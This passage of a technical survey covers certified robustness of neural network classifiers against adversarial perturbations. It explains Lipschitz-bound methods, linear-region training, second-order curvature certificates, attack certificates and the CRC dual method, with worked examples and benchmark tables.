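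$$\|W_3W_2W_1\|_2, \quad \|W_3W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2, \quad \|W_3\|_2\|W_2W_1\|_2, \quad \|W_3\|_2\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2 .$$

In general, LipLT averages over all ways to cut the chain of matrices into consecutive blocks. Cutting between every pair of adjacent matrices gives the layer-product bound, and no other way gives a larger value. The number of ways doubles with each added layer, but a recursion computes the average with a number of norm computations quadratic in the depth. In the three-layer example above, LipLT lowers the global bound from 15.6 to 13.1, and the true global constant is 9.9.

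For Fazlyab and colleagues' trained MNIST network, $\sqrt{2}$ times the layer-product bound was 2,760. LipLT lowered this to 420, and bounding each logit difference separately lowered the average bound to 64. Certificates computed with 64 are about 43 times as large as those computed with 2,760.

The table compares the training methods on convolutional networks of similar size, all with ReLU or clipped ReLU units. Certified accuracy is measured at a 2-norm radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

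| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 86.5% | 40.5% | 63.1% | 38.1% |
| GloRo | 92.9% | 50.1% | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 96.3% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 64.2% |

Accuracy under attack rose along with certified accuracy, which suggests that tighter proofs alone don't explain the improvement. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 68.9% for GloRo, 78.2% for Huang and colleagues and 88.0% for Fazlyab and colleagues. The last figure is 25 points above the corresponding certified accuracy, a large gap that tighter bounds or stronger attacks could narrow.

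The results on Tiny-ImageNet are less favourable. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their network as on par with the state of the art there, but it had a certified accuracy of 18.0% at 36/255 and a clean accuracy of 24.0%, compared with 23.4% and 36.9% for the MaxMin network of Huang and colleagues. With 200 classes, there are 19,900 logit differences to bound, and Fazlyab and colleagues list this computation among their method's limitations.

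### Enlarging the linear regions

In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) train ReLU networks to have large linear regions around the data. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, so the network is linear and its slope is known exactly, without a Lipschitz bound.

Let $v_i(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $i$. Inside the linear region around $x$, both $v_i$ and the logit differences $g_j$ are linear functions. The distances from $x$ to the edge of the region and to the decision boundary of the linear function are

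$$d_B(x) = \min_i \frac{|v_i(x)|}{\|\nabla v_i(x)\|_q}, \qquad d_D(x) = \min_j \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}.$$

If $d_D$ is the smaller number, the nearest point of the linear decision boundary lies within the region, and $d_D$ is exactly the true distance. Otherwise the network might bend beyond the edge of the region, and the certificate is $d_B$. The penalty acts on both distances:

$$\max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

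The penalty is zero once the distances exceed the chosen targets $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$. Suppose both targets are 0.5, the nearest switch is 0.3 away and the linear decision boundary is 0.4 away. The certificate is then 0.3 and the penalty is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. Moving the switch out to 0.45 would raise the certificate to 0.4 and make it exact.

Penalizing only the distance to the decision boundary works much less well than the full penalty. On MNIST networks with ten hidden layers, dropping the penalty's first term reduced the average certified 2-norm distance from 0.48 to 0.20, although it slightly increased the attack radius, from 1.48 to 1.62.

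For their main results, Croce and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training and used existing verifiers, which gave slightly better bounds than their own formula. The table gives results for their convolutional networks. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing. The last column is an upper bound on robust accuracy, mostly from attacks.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Upper bound |
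|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | maximum, 0.1 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | maximum, 0.1 | 85.5% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs | maximum, 4/255 | 85.1% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 2/255 | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| MNIST | 2-norm, 0.3 | 97.9% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2-norm, 0.3 | 86.6% | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Traffic signs | 2-norm, 0.2 | 84.7% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
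| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.1 | 62.3% | 46.7% | 56.1% |

For the maximum norm, the researchers could also run a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with a limit of two minutes per image. On MNIST, it closed the gap entirely. For the 2-norm, the verifier nearly always ran out of time, and the gaps are mostly wider.

The penalty also made exact verification much faster, because few units can switch within the ball around an image and the verifier has few cases to check. Verifying 1,000 images on an MNIST network took between 35 and 79 minutes with the penalty and settled at least 99.3% of them, compared with almost 2,000 minutes without it, when hardly any were certified.

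For some inputs, the formula for $d_D$ gives the exact distance without a verifier. In a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, it was exact for 99.97% of the test images, and the distances were on average 0.6% longer than the lower bounds from a convex-relaxation verifier. The formula was exact for 11% of the images on Fashion-MNIST, 0.2% on MNIST, and almost none in convolutional networks.

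### Whether loose bounds restrict the network too much

Huang and colleagues motivate their method by objecting to training on global bounds. If the bound is several times the true Lipschitz constant, keeping it small forces the network to be several times flatter than robustness requires, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily.

The usual reply is that training makes the bound tight. Different weights can compute the same function with different layer-product bounds, as the rescaling of a single ReLU unit showed, so training can lower the bound without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that for linear layers which together compute the identity, the bound is at its minimum exactly when it is tight. They have only a partial theory for nonlinear networks. In experiments by Tsuzuku and colleagues, training removed most of the estimated looseness of the global bound.

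Even if the bound is tight after training, training may have excluded better networks whose robustness could not be proven with the bound. A fairer test is to give different methods the same Lipschitz limit and compare how well the resulting networks fit the data, as Kuang and colleagues did in 2026.

They trained small MNIST classifiers under ten limits between 10 and 100. For the layer-product bound, they added a multiple of the bound to the loss. Every 200 steps, they raised the multiple if the bound exceeded the limit and lowered it otherwise. They did this for ReLU networks and for networks with a new activation function, which turns each value $v$ into the pair $(\cos v, \sin v)$. The slopes of the pair are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, whose squares always add to 1, so they can't both be zero and make the bound loose. They compared these networks with others, including ones built from CPL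 and Sandwich, two kinds of ReLU layer with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The table shows training losses for four of the limits.

| Limit | CPL | Sandwich | Layer product, ReLU | Layer product, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
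| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine and sine networks had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. With ReLU, training on the layer-product bound did well at the loosest limits but was about ten times worse than CPL at the strictest.

The strict limits matter more for certificates. If one rival class accounts for most of the loss, a loss of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ means a lead of about 8, which gives a $\sqrt{2}$ certificate of about 0.57 at a limit of 10. At a limit of 100, the best loss in the table means a lead of about 19 but a certificate of only 0.13. Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy. These rough figures are well below the radius of 1.58 in the MNIST comparison above.

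A second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz limit of 1. The cosine and sine networks had errors 12–24% below those of principal component analysis, the best linear method. ReLU networks trained on the same bound did not beat the linear method at any size and usually did worse.

So for ReLU networks the objection largely holds at strict limits, even with training on the bound. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues and Fazlyab and colleagues found that tighter bounds on ReLU networks gave both higher clean accuracy and larger certificates on CIFAR-10. The cosine and sine networks show that changing the activation function can remove much of the disadvantage, at least on MNIST.

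### Orthogonal layers and the current results

The most successful recent networks have a tight bound by construction. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so layers built from them can't be misaligned, and a chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. With suitable activation functions, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and this bound is usually close to the true value. The amount $\sqrt{2}\,rL$ in the loss is then fixed, and training only has to increase the margins.

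In the 2023 comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues, the best network of this type certified 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, about the same as the 64.2% for their own method. Since then, researchers have improved such networks with more data and larger models. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

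Size was harder to increase, because keeping large matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation. Most earlier Lipschitz-certified networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion. Their optimizer multiplies each orthogonal matrix by $\exp(A)$, where $A$ is a small matrix with $A^\top = -A$. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so the product stays orthogonal. For the smallest steps, approximating $\exp(A)$ by $I + A + \frac{1}{2}A^2$ is accurate enough, and the program removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

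LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Averaging neighbours, for instance, turns alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. A kernel with a single entry of 1 only shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

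Hu and colleagues report the best clean and certified accuracy for Lipschitz-based methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points at a 2-norm radius of 1, and accuracy kept rising with model size. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

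LipNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers, the architecture behind most large AI models, but leaves out their central component. An attention layer replaces each token (a vector representing a word or a patch of an image) with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. Take three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The output for the first token is

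$$\frac{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j}},$$

and its slope with respect to $x_1$ is $(2t^2+1)/3$. This is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. No single number bounds the slope for all inputs, so standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

Bounding the tokens also bounds the slope, but the slope's bound grows with the square of the tokens' size. Researchers have replaced the dot products with negative squared distances, which give a finite constant that grows with sequence length, or with a scaled cosine similarity. According to Brau and colleagues, these changes have so far been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification, and no transformer has certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

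## The second-order certificate: using a curvature bound

The certificates so far divide the margin by a bound on the steepest slope, even when the network is nearly flat at the input. The second-order certificate instead starts from the exact slope at the input, computed with one backward pass, and uses a curvature bound to limit how fast the slope can rise from there.

### The closed form

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the certificate as a formula. For one rival class $j$, write $m = g_j(x)$ for the logit difference at the input, $s = \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q$ for its slope there, and $r = \|\delta\|_p$ for the size of a perturbation. The proof begins with the same line integral as the first-order theorem, but separates out the gradient at $x$:

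$$g_j(x+\delta) = m + \langle \nabla g_j(x), \delta\rangle + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta) - \nabla g_j(x),\, \delta\rangle\, dt.$$

By Hölder's inequality, the second term is at least $-sr$. In the integral, the input has moved a distance $tr$ from $x$, so the gradient has changed by at most $Ktr$, and the inner product is at least $-Ktr^2$. Since $t$ averages $1/2$ over the path,

$$g_j(x+\delta) \geq m - sr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2 .$$

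Class $c$ keeps its lead over $j$ as long as the right side is positive. Setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation in $r$, whose positive solution is the certificate:

$$r_j = \frac{-s + \sqrt{s^2 + 2Km}}{K} = \frac{2m}{s + \sqrt{s^2 + 2Km}} .$$

In the worked example, the margin was 1, the slope at the input was 0.5, and the slope never exceeded 2. The global slope limit gave a certificate of 0.5, and the limit of $0.5 + R$ for a ball of radius $R$ gave 0.78. A curvature bound of $K = 1$ gives a certificate of $-0.5 + \sqrt{0.25 + 2} = 1.0$.

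The increase from 0.78 to 1.0 requires no new information about the slope, because a curvature bound of 1 already implies the limit of $0.5 + R$. The gain comes from adding up the slope limits along the path instead of using the largest one throughout, which halves the contribution of the curvature. This gain is at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, reached when the slope at the input is zero, and it disappears as $K$ approaches zero.

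With $K = 0$, the second form of the formula becomes $m/s$, the exact answer for a linear classifier. With $s = 0$, it becomes $\sqrt{2m/K}$, so a curvature bound that is four times too large halves the radius, whereas a slope bound that is four times too large divides the radius by four.

With several rivals, the certificate is again the smallest $r_j$, but each rival now also has its own curvature bound. Suppose a second rival in the example has $m = 2$, $s = 1$ and $K = 4$. Its ratio of margin to slope is 2, the same as for the first rival, but its radius is only 0.78, so it determines the certificate.

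### What the curvature bound has to cover

The proof only compares the gradient at $x$ with gradients at other points, so it needs $\|\nabla g_j(x+\delta) - \nabla g_j(x)\|_q \leq K\|\delta\|_p$ only for the given $x$ and all $\delta$. Entesari and colleagues call the smallest such $K$ an anchored Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and it can be well below the global one. If this bound holds only within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the certified radius cannot exceed $R$.

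The second-order certificate requires a continuous gradient, but second derivatives need not exist everywhere. The ELU activation, which outputs $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z - 1$ for negative ones, meets this requirement even though its second derivative jumps at zero. ReLU does not, so the second-order certificate, unlike the first-order one, does not extend to ReLU networks. For example, the logit difference $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 1)$ has a margin of 1 and a slope of zero at $x = 0$, and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Taking $K = 0$ from the second derivative would give an infinite radius, but the decision boundary is at $x = 0.2$.

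For the maximum norm, $K$ has to bound changes in the gradient measured in the 1-norm. Most methods bound curvature in the 2-norm, and converting the result makes the certificate much weaker. A perturbation of maximum norm $r$ in $d$ dimensions can have a 2-norm of $r\sqrt{d}$, so the curvature term grows to $\frac{1}{2}Kdr^2$. For an MNIST image, that makes it 784 times larger.

Weng and colleagues had published the same formula in 2018, in their extension of CLEVER, with the largest Hessian norm in a ball as $K$. They estimated that norm by sampling, so their scores are not certificates. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) gives an expression of the same form for the loss of a two-class network. It replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation at the input and uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there as the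 curvature. This isn't a certificate either, because the Hessian at one input does not bound the curvature at others.

Their analysis shows that the formula can underestimate the distance because it assumes that the function bends most strongly in the direction in which it falls fastest. If the two directions coincide, the formula is exact for the quadratic approximation. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine of the angle between them was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. These figures are for the loss, which bends along its own gradient even where the logits are linear, so the alignment may be weaker for logit differences.

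### When curvature beats slope

Within distance $r$, a slope bound $L$ allows the logit difference to fall by $Lr$, and a curvature bound allows it to fall by $sr + \frac{1}{2}Kr^2$. The second number is smaller when

$$r \leq \frac{2(L - s)}{K},$$

a condition that Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, state for a fixed radius. To compare certificates, set $r$ to the slope certificate $m/L$. The curvature certificate is at least as large whenever

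$$K \leq \frac{2L(L-s)}{m} .$$

In the example, the right side is $2 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 6$, so any curvature bound up to 6 matches or beats the certificate of 0.5. Matching 0.78 requires a curvature bound of at most 2.

The curvature bound therefore certifies a larger radius at inputs where the network's gradient is much smaller than $L$ and the margin is small. The margin matters because both radii grow with it, and the curvature term grows with the square of the radius. Because the condition uses proven bounds rather than the true constants, a loose $L$ makes it easier to satisfy and a loose $K$ makes it harder. For deep networks, the main difficulty is computing a small enough $K$.

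The sampled scores of Weng and colleagues fit this only partly. They compared first-order and second-order scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units. When the rival class was the runner-up, where the margin is smallest, the second-order score was larger for 82% of the images. The share was 24% for a random rival class and 46% for the least likely class, where the margin should be largest. Margin alone cannot explain the rise from 24% to 46%, and errors in the estimates may contribute to it.

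A certifier doesn't have to choose between the two bounds. Entesari and Fazlyab compute both and keep the better one. Adding up the slope along the path does better still, because at distance $t$ the slope is at most the smaller of $s + Kt$ and $L$. Once the path is long enough for the slope limit to take over, the radius is

$$\frac{m}{L} + \frac{(L-s)^2}{2KL},$$

which always exceeds $m/L$. The table continues the worked example with different curvature bounds.

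| $K$ | Curvature alone | Curvature with slope limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Even the bound of 10, which is useless alone, raises the slope certificate from 0.50 to 0.56.

Knowing the gradient helps more when the slope bound is loose. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, found only small gains for classifiers that average their output over Gaussian noise. The noise level limits the slope and curvature of every such classifier. This slope limit is already fairly tight, whereas the proven slope bound of an ordinary network can be many times too large. If the top class has a probability of 0.99 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability alone gives a certificate of 2.33. Knowing that the gradient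 is zero, the most favourable case, raises this to about 2.58. No proof that uses only the probability and the gradient's size can give a larger certificate. The gradient's size must also be estimated from noisy samples. The paper's estimator needs more samples as the input dimension grows, and its error reduces the gain.

One can also use a further derivative. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the Hessian at the input and bound how fast it changes. If $\lambda$ is the strongest downward curvature at $x$ (zero if there is none) and $T$ is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, the logit difference falls by at most

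$$sr + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}Tr^3 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $T = 1$, the certificate in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.18. This bound is better than the one from $K$ for radii up to $3(K-\lambda)/T$, which is 2.4 here.

The experiment was on a small tanh network that steers a simulated quadrotor, rather than on a classifier. The verifier splits the set of possible inputs into pieces until the bounds are tight enough. At the looser of two tolerances, using the extra derivative cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At the stricter tolerance, it cut the number of pieces to about a quarter but saved almost no time (531 seconds against 555), because each piece took longer.

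### The attack certificate

The curvature bound also limits how much the slope can flatten out. Suppose an attacker moves the input a distance $r$ straight against the gradient, with distances measured in the 2-norm. The logit difference starts to fall at rate $s$, and the curvature can slow this by at most $Kt$ at distance $t$, so

$$g_j(x+\delta) \leq m - sr + \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2 .$$

If the right side reaches zero, class $j$ has certainly caught up. This happens only if $2Km \leq s^2$, and the smallest such distance is

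$$\bar r_j = \frac{s - \sqrt{s^2 - 2Km}}{K} .$$

Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. It proves that a perturbation of that size succeeds, or at least produces a tie, and it gives the direction of that perturbation. One vulnerable pair of classes is enough for an attack, so the certificate for the input is the smallest $\bar r_j$ among the rival classes that meet the condition.

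The worked example has no attack certificate at $K = 1$, because $2Km = 2$ exceeds $s^2 = 0.25$. The gradient could shrink to zero before the other class's score equals the predicted class's score. At $K = 0.1$, the attack certificate is 2.76 and the robustness certificate is 1.71. The true distance to the decision boundary lies between them, and the certificates don't determine whether a perturbation with a size in that range can change the prediction. Halving $K$ to 0.05 narrows the range to 1.83–2.25.

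When an attack certificate exists, the undecided zone cannot be very wide. The condition $2Km \leq s^2$ implies $\bar r_j \leq 2m/s$ and $r_j \geq 0.83\,m/s$, so for one rival the two differ by a factor of at most 2.41. Many inputs fail this condition, and for them the curvature bound gives no upper limit.

Entesari and colleagues computed both certificates for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained to have low curvature. Its clean accuracy was 56.19%, and its certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 36/255 was 47.16%. Of the 5,619 correctly classified images, 808 had an attack certificate, and 645 of those certificates were at most 36/255. Robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 49.74%, which leaves 2.58% of the test images undecided.

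Projected gradient descent, an ordinary attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient, did better. It reduced accuracy to 48.46% at the same radius, so it succeeded on 773 images. An attack certificate saves little work, although Entesari and colleagues argue that it makes attacking the image unnecessary. Running the network once on the altered image would confirm the attack, and iterative attacks often find a shorter perturbation. An attack certificate also ignores limits on pixel values, so the perturbation it describes may not produce a valid image. These limits don't invalidate a robustness certificate, because restricting the attacker can't make an input less safe.

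### The distance problem and its dual

The closed form describes the network near an input with three numbers, and it must hold for every function that shares them. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, let the certifier evaluate the actual network at other inputs as well. Their Curvature-based Robustness Certificate, or CRC, starts from the distance problem in the 2-norm:

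$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x+\delta) = 0 .$$

Like the general search for the smallest adversarial perturbation, this problem is not convex, so a direct search could return a boundary point that is not the nearest. It therefore would not give a certificate.

Lagrangian duality turns this into a problem whose answer is always a lower bound. Choose a number $\eta \geq 0$, the multiplier, and add the constraint to the objective with that weight:

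$$D(\eta) = \min_\delta \Big[\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \eta\, g_j(x+\delta) \Big] .$$

Any perturbation that reaches the boundary makes the second term zero, so half the perturbation's squared length is at least the minimum $D(\eta)$. The distance to the boundary is then at least $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ for every multiplier $\eta$ with $D(\eta) \ge 0$. The certifier searches for the multiplier that gives the largest lower bound.

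This works only if the inner minimum is the global one. A local minimum has a value that is too high and could produce a false certificate. The curvature bound removes the danger for small multipliers. The Hessian of $\frac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the identity matrix, with all eigenvalues equal to 1. The Hessian of $\eta g_j$ has no eigenvalue below $-\eta K$. Every eigenvalue of the sum is then at least $1 - \eta K$, which is positive for

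$$0 \leq \eta < \frac{1}{K} .$$

In this range the inner objective is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum that gradient descent can find, however irregular the network is elsewhere. A numerical solver stops slightly short of the minimum, but convexity also limits that error. If the remaining gradient has norm $e$, subtracting $e^2/(2(1-\eta K))$ from the computed value gives a valid lower bound, apart from rounding.

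The outer search is over a single number, the multiplier $\eta$. The function $D$ is concave, and its slope at $\eta$ equals the logit difference at the inner minimizer. Raising $\eta$ improves the bound while class $c$ still leads there, and $\eta$ is too large once class $j$ leads, so bisection finds the best value.

The table shows the calculation for the worst function allowed in the worked example. This function falls as $1 - 0.5t - 0.5t^2$ along one direction and has curvature $-1$ in every direction.

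| Multiplier | Distance of minimizer from $x$ | Logit difference there | Lower bound $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | −0.88 | 0.97 |

Every entry in the last column is a valid certificate, so an imprecise search over multipliers gives a smaller radius but still a sound one. The distances in the second column are not all valid certificates, because the last one, 1.50, overshoots the boundary.

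### Why the answer can be exact

At the multiplier 2/3, the minimizer lies exactly on the decision boundary. Whenever this happens, CRC has found the true distance for that rival. Let $\delta^*$ be the minimizer, with $g_j(x+\delta^*) = 0$. Any other perturbation $\delta$ that reaches the boundary also has a second term of zero, so comparing the two values of the inner objective gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta^*\|_2^2 .$$

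No perturbation that produces a tie is shorter than $\delta^*$. Since $\delta^*$ itself produces a tie, the attacker can attain this lower bound. A certificate from a slope bound can establish attainability only in special cases.

Nonconvex problems usually have a gap between their primal and dual optimal values. For a quadratic logit difference, there is no gap if the search covers every multiplier that makes the inner problem convex. This follows from the S-lemma, a result from control theory about pairs of quadratic functions. *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, by Pólik and Terlaky, covers its proofs and applications. Networks are not quadratic, and $K$ may be larger than the true curvature, so CRC has to check whether its minimizer reached the boundary.

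The search is certain to succeed if $8Km \leq 3s^2$. At the multiplier $1/K$, the logit difference at the minimizer is at most $m - 3s^2/(8K)$, which is then zero or negative, so the search must have met the boundary on the way. The condition is not necessary, since the function in the table fails it by a wide margin and CRC is still exact there. How often a network satisfies the condition in practice depends mainly on how small training has made $K$.

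### Comparison with the closed form

For the same $K$, the dual value never gives a smaller radius than the closed form. The lower bound on $g_j$ from the closed form's proof also holds inside the inner objective. A perturbation of length $r$ gives that objective a value of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \eta\big(m - sr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2\big) .$$

Let $\rho$ be the closed-form radius, at which the bracket is zero, and choose $\eta = \rho/(s + K\rho)$. When the slope $s$ is positive, $\eta < 1/K$ and the expression is smallest at $r = \rho$, where it equals $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$. Hence $D(\eta) \geq \frac{1}{2}\rho^2$, and $\sqrt{2D(\eta)} \geq \rho$. In the example, $\rho = 1$ and $\eta = 1/1.5 = 2/3$, which matches the table. Both methods give 1.0 there because the example function is the worst case assumed in the closed form. For any other function with the same margin, slope and curvature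 bound, the dual can be larger.

The closed form needs one gradient per rival class, while CRC solves an optimization problem for each one, which takes many evaluations of the network. Entesari and colleagues also value the closed form because a training program can differentiate it directly.

The comparison changes when the minimizer does not reach the boundary. Singla and Feizi report the distance from the input to the minimizer, $\|\delta^*\|_2$, and not $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$. This distance is still a valid certificate as long as class $c$ leads at the minimizer. Take any perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $\delta^*$. Its value in the inner objective is at least that of $\delta^*$, but its first term is no larger, so its second term must be at least as large:

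$$g_j(x+\delta) \geq g_j(x+\delta^*) > 0 .$$

The minimizer is thus the point in the ball of radius $\|\delta^*\|_2$ where the margin of class $c$ over class $j$ is smallest, and that margin is still positive.

The reported distance can be much too small, though. Suppose the logit difference in the example is linear, with margin 1 and slope 0.5. The true distance is then 2, but the smallest curvature bound $K$ the certifier can prove is above zero.

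| $K$ | Closed form | Distance to minimizer | $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At $K = 0.25$ the minimizer reaches the boundary and CRC is exact, while the closed form gives only 1.46. For the larger values of $K$, the multiplier stops at $1/K$ before the minimizer reaches the boundary, and the reported distance falls below the closed form. The extreme case is an input where the slope is zero. The minimizer then stays at the input for every multiplier below $1/K$, so the reported distance is zero, although the closed form certifies $\sqrt{2m/K}$.

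The loss comes from discarding the lead that remains at the minimizer. Since

$$2D(\eta) = \|\delta^*\|_2^2 + 2\eta\, g_j(x+\delta^*),$$

a certifier that has already computed both terms can report $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ with no further runs of the network. At the best multiplier in the range, that radius is never smaller than the reported distance or the closed form.

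## Bounding the curvature of a network

Both second-order certificates need a proven curvature bound $K$ for each logit difference. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi write the Hessian as an explicit formula and bound the parts that change with the input.

### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Linear layers have no curvature, so all of a network's curvature comes from its activation functions. If a hidden unit receives the value $z$ and outputs $\sigma(z)$, the chain rule gives

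$$\nabla^2 \sigma(z) = \sigma''(z)\, \nabla z\, \nabla z^\top + \sigma'(z)\, \nabla^2 z .$$

The first term is new curvature, which the unit adds along the direction in which $z$ changes fastest. The second is curvature from earlier layers, scaled by the unit's slope. Applying this rule from the first layer to the output and collecting the terms gives, for a network with $N$ weight matrices,

$$\nabla^2 g_j(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} B_l^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(F_l \odot \sigma''(z_l)\big)\, B_l ,$$

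where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $z_l$ holds the inputs to the units of layer $l$, and $\sigma''(z_l)$ is how sharply each unit bends there. The matrix $B_l$ contains the derivatives of $z_l$ with respect to the pixels. The vector $F_l$ contains the derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the layer's outputs, so a unit that bends sharply but hardly affects the two scores contributes little.

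$B_l$ appears twice because curvature grows with the square of the factor by which the input is stretched. For example, $\sigma(3x)$ has three times the slope of $\sigma(x)$ at corresponding points, but nine times the second derivative.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, $B_1$ is the first weight matrix and $F_1$ is the difference between two rows of the second. Neither depends on the input. If $u_r$ are the input weights of unit $r$ and $a_r$ is the difference between its output weights for classes $c$ and $j$, the formula becomes

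$$\nabla^2 g_j(x) = \sum_r a_r\, \sigma''(z_r)\, u_r u_r^\top .$$

Only the numbers $\sigma''(z_r)$ change with $x$, and for common smooth activations they stay within a fixed range.

| Activation | Largest slope | Range of second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | −0.77 to 0.77 |

Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, a sigmoid network needs larger weights than a tanh network to compute the same function. The small numbers for the sigmoid are therefore not an advantage in themselves.

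To bound the largest eigenvalue, Singla and Feizi replace each $\sigma''(z_r)$ with the endpoint of its range that maximizes $a_r\sigma''(z_r)$. The resulting matrix $P$ is the same for all inputs, and its largest eigenvalue bounds the upward curvature everywhere. Choosing the opposite endpoints gives a matrix $N$ whose smallest eigenvalue bounds the downward curvature.

Take the two hidden units from the earlier slope example, with input weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and output weight differences 2 and −1, and let the activation be softplus. The Hessian is

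$$2\,\sigma''(z_1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \sigma''(z_2)\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the two matrices has eigenvalues 1 and 0. For $P$, the first of the two second derivatives takes its maximum of 0.25 and the second is 0, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.5. For $N$, the first is 0 and the second takes its maximum, so the smallest eigenvalue is −0.25. At an input where $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, the actual eigenvalues are 0.43 and −0.18, both within the proven range.

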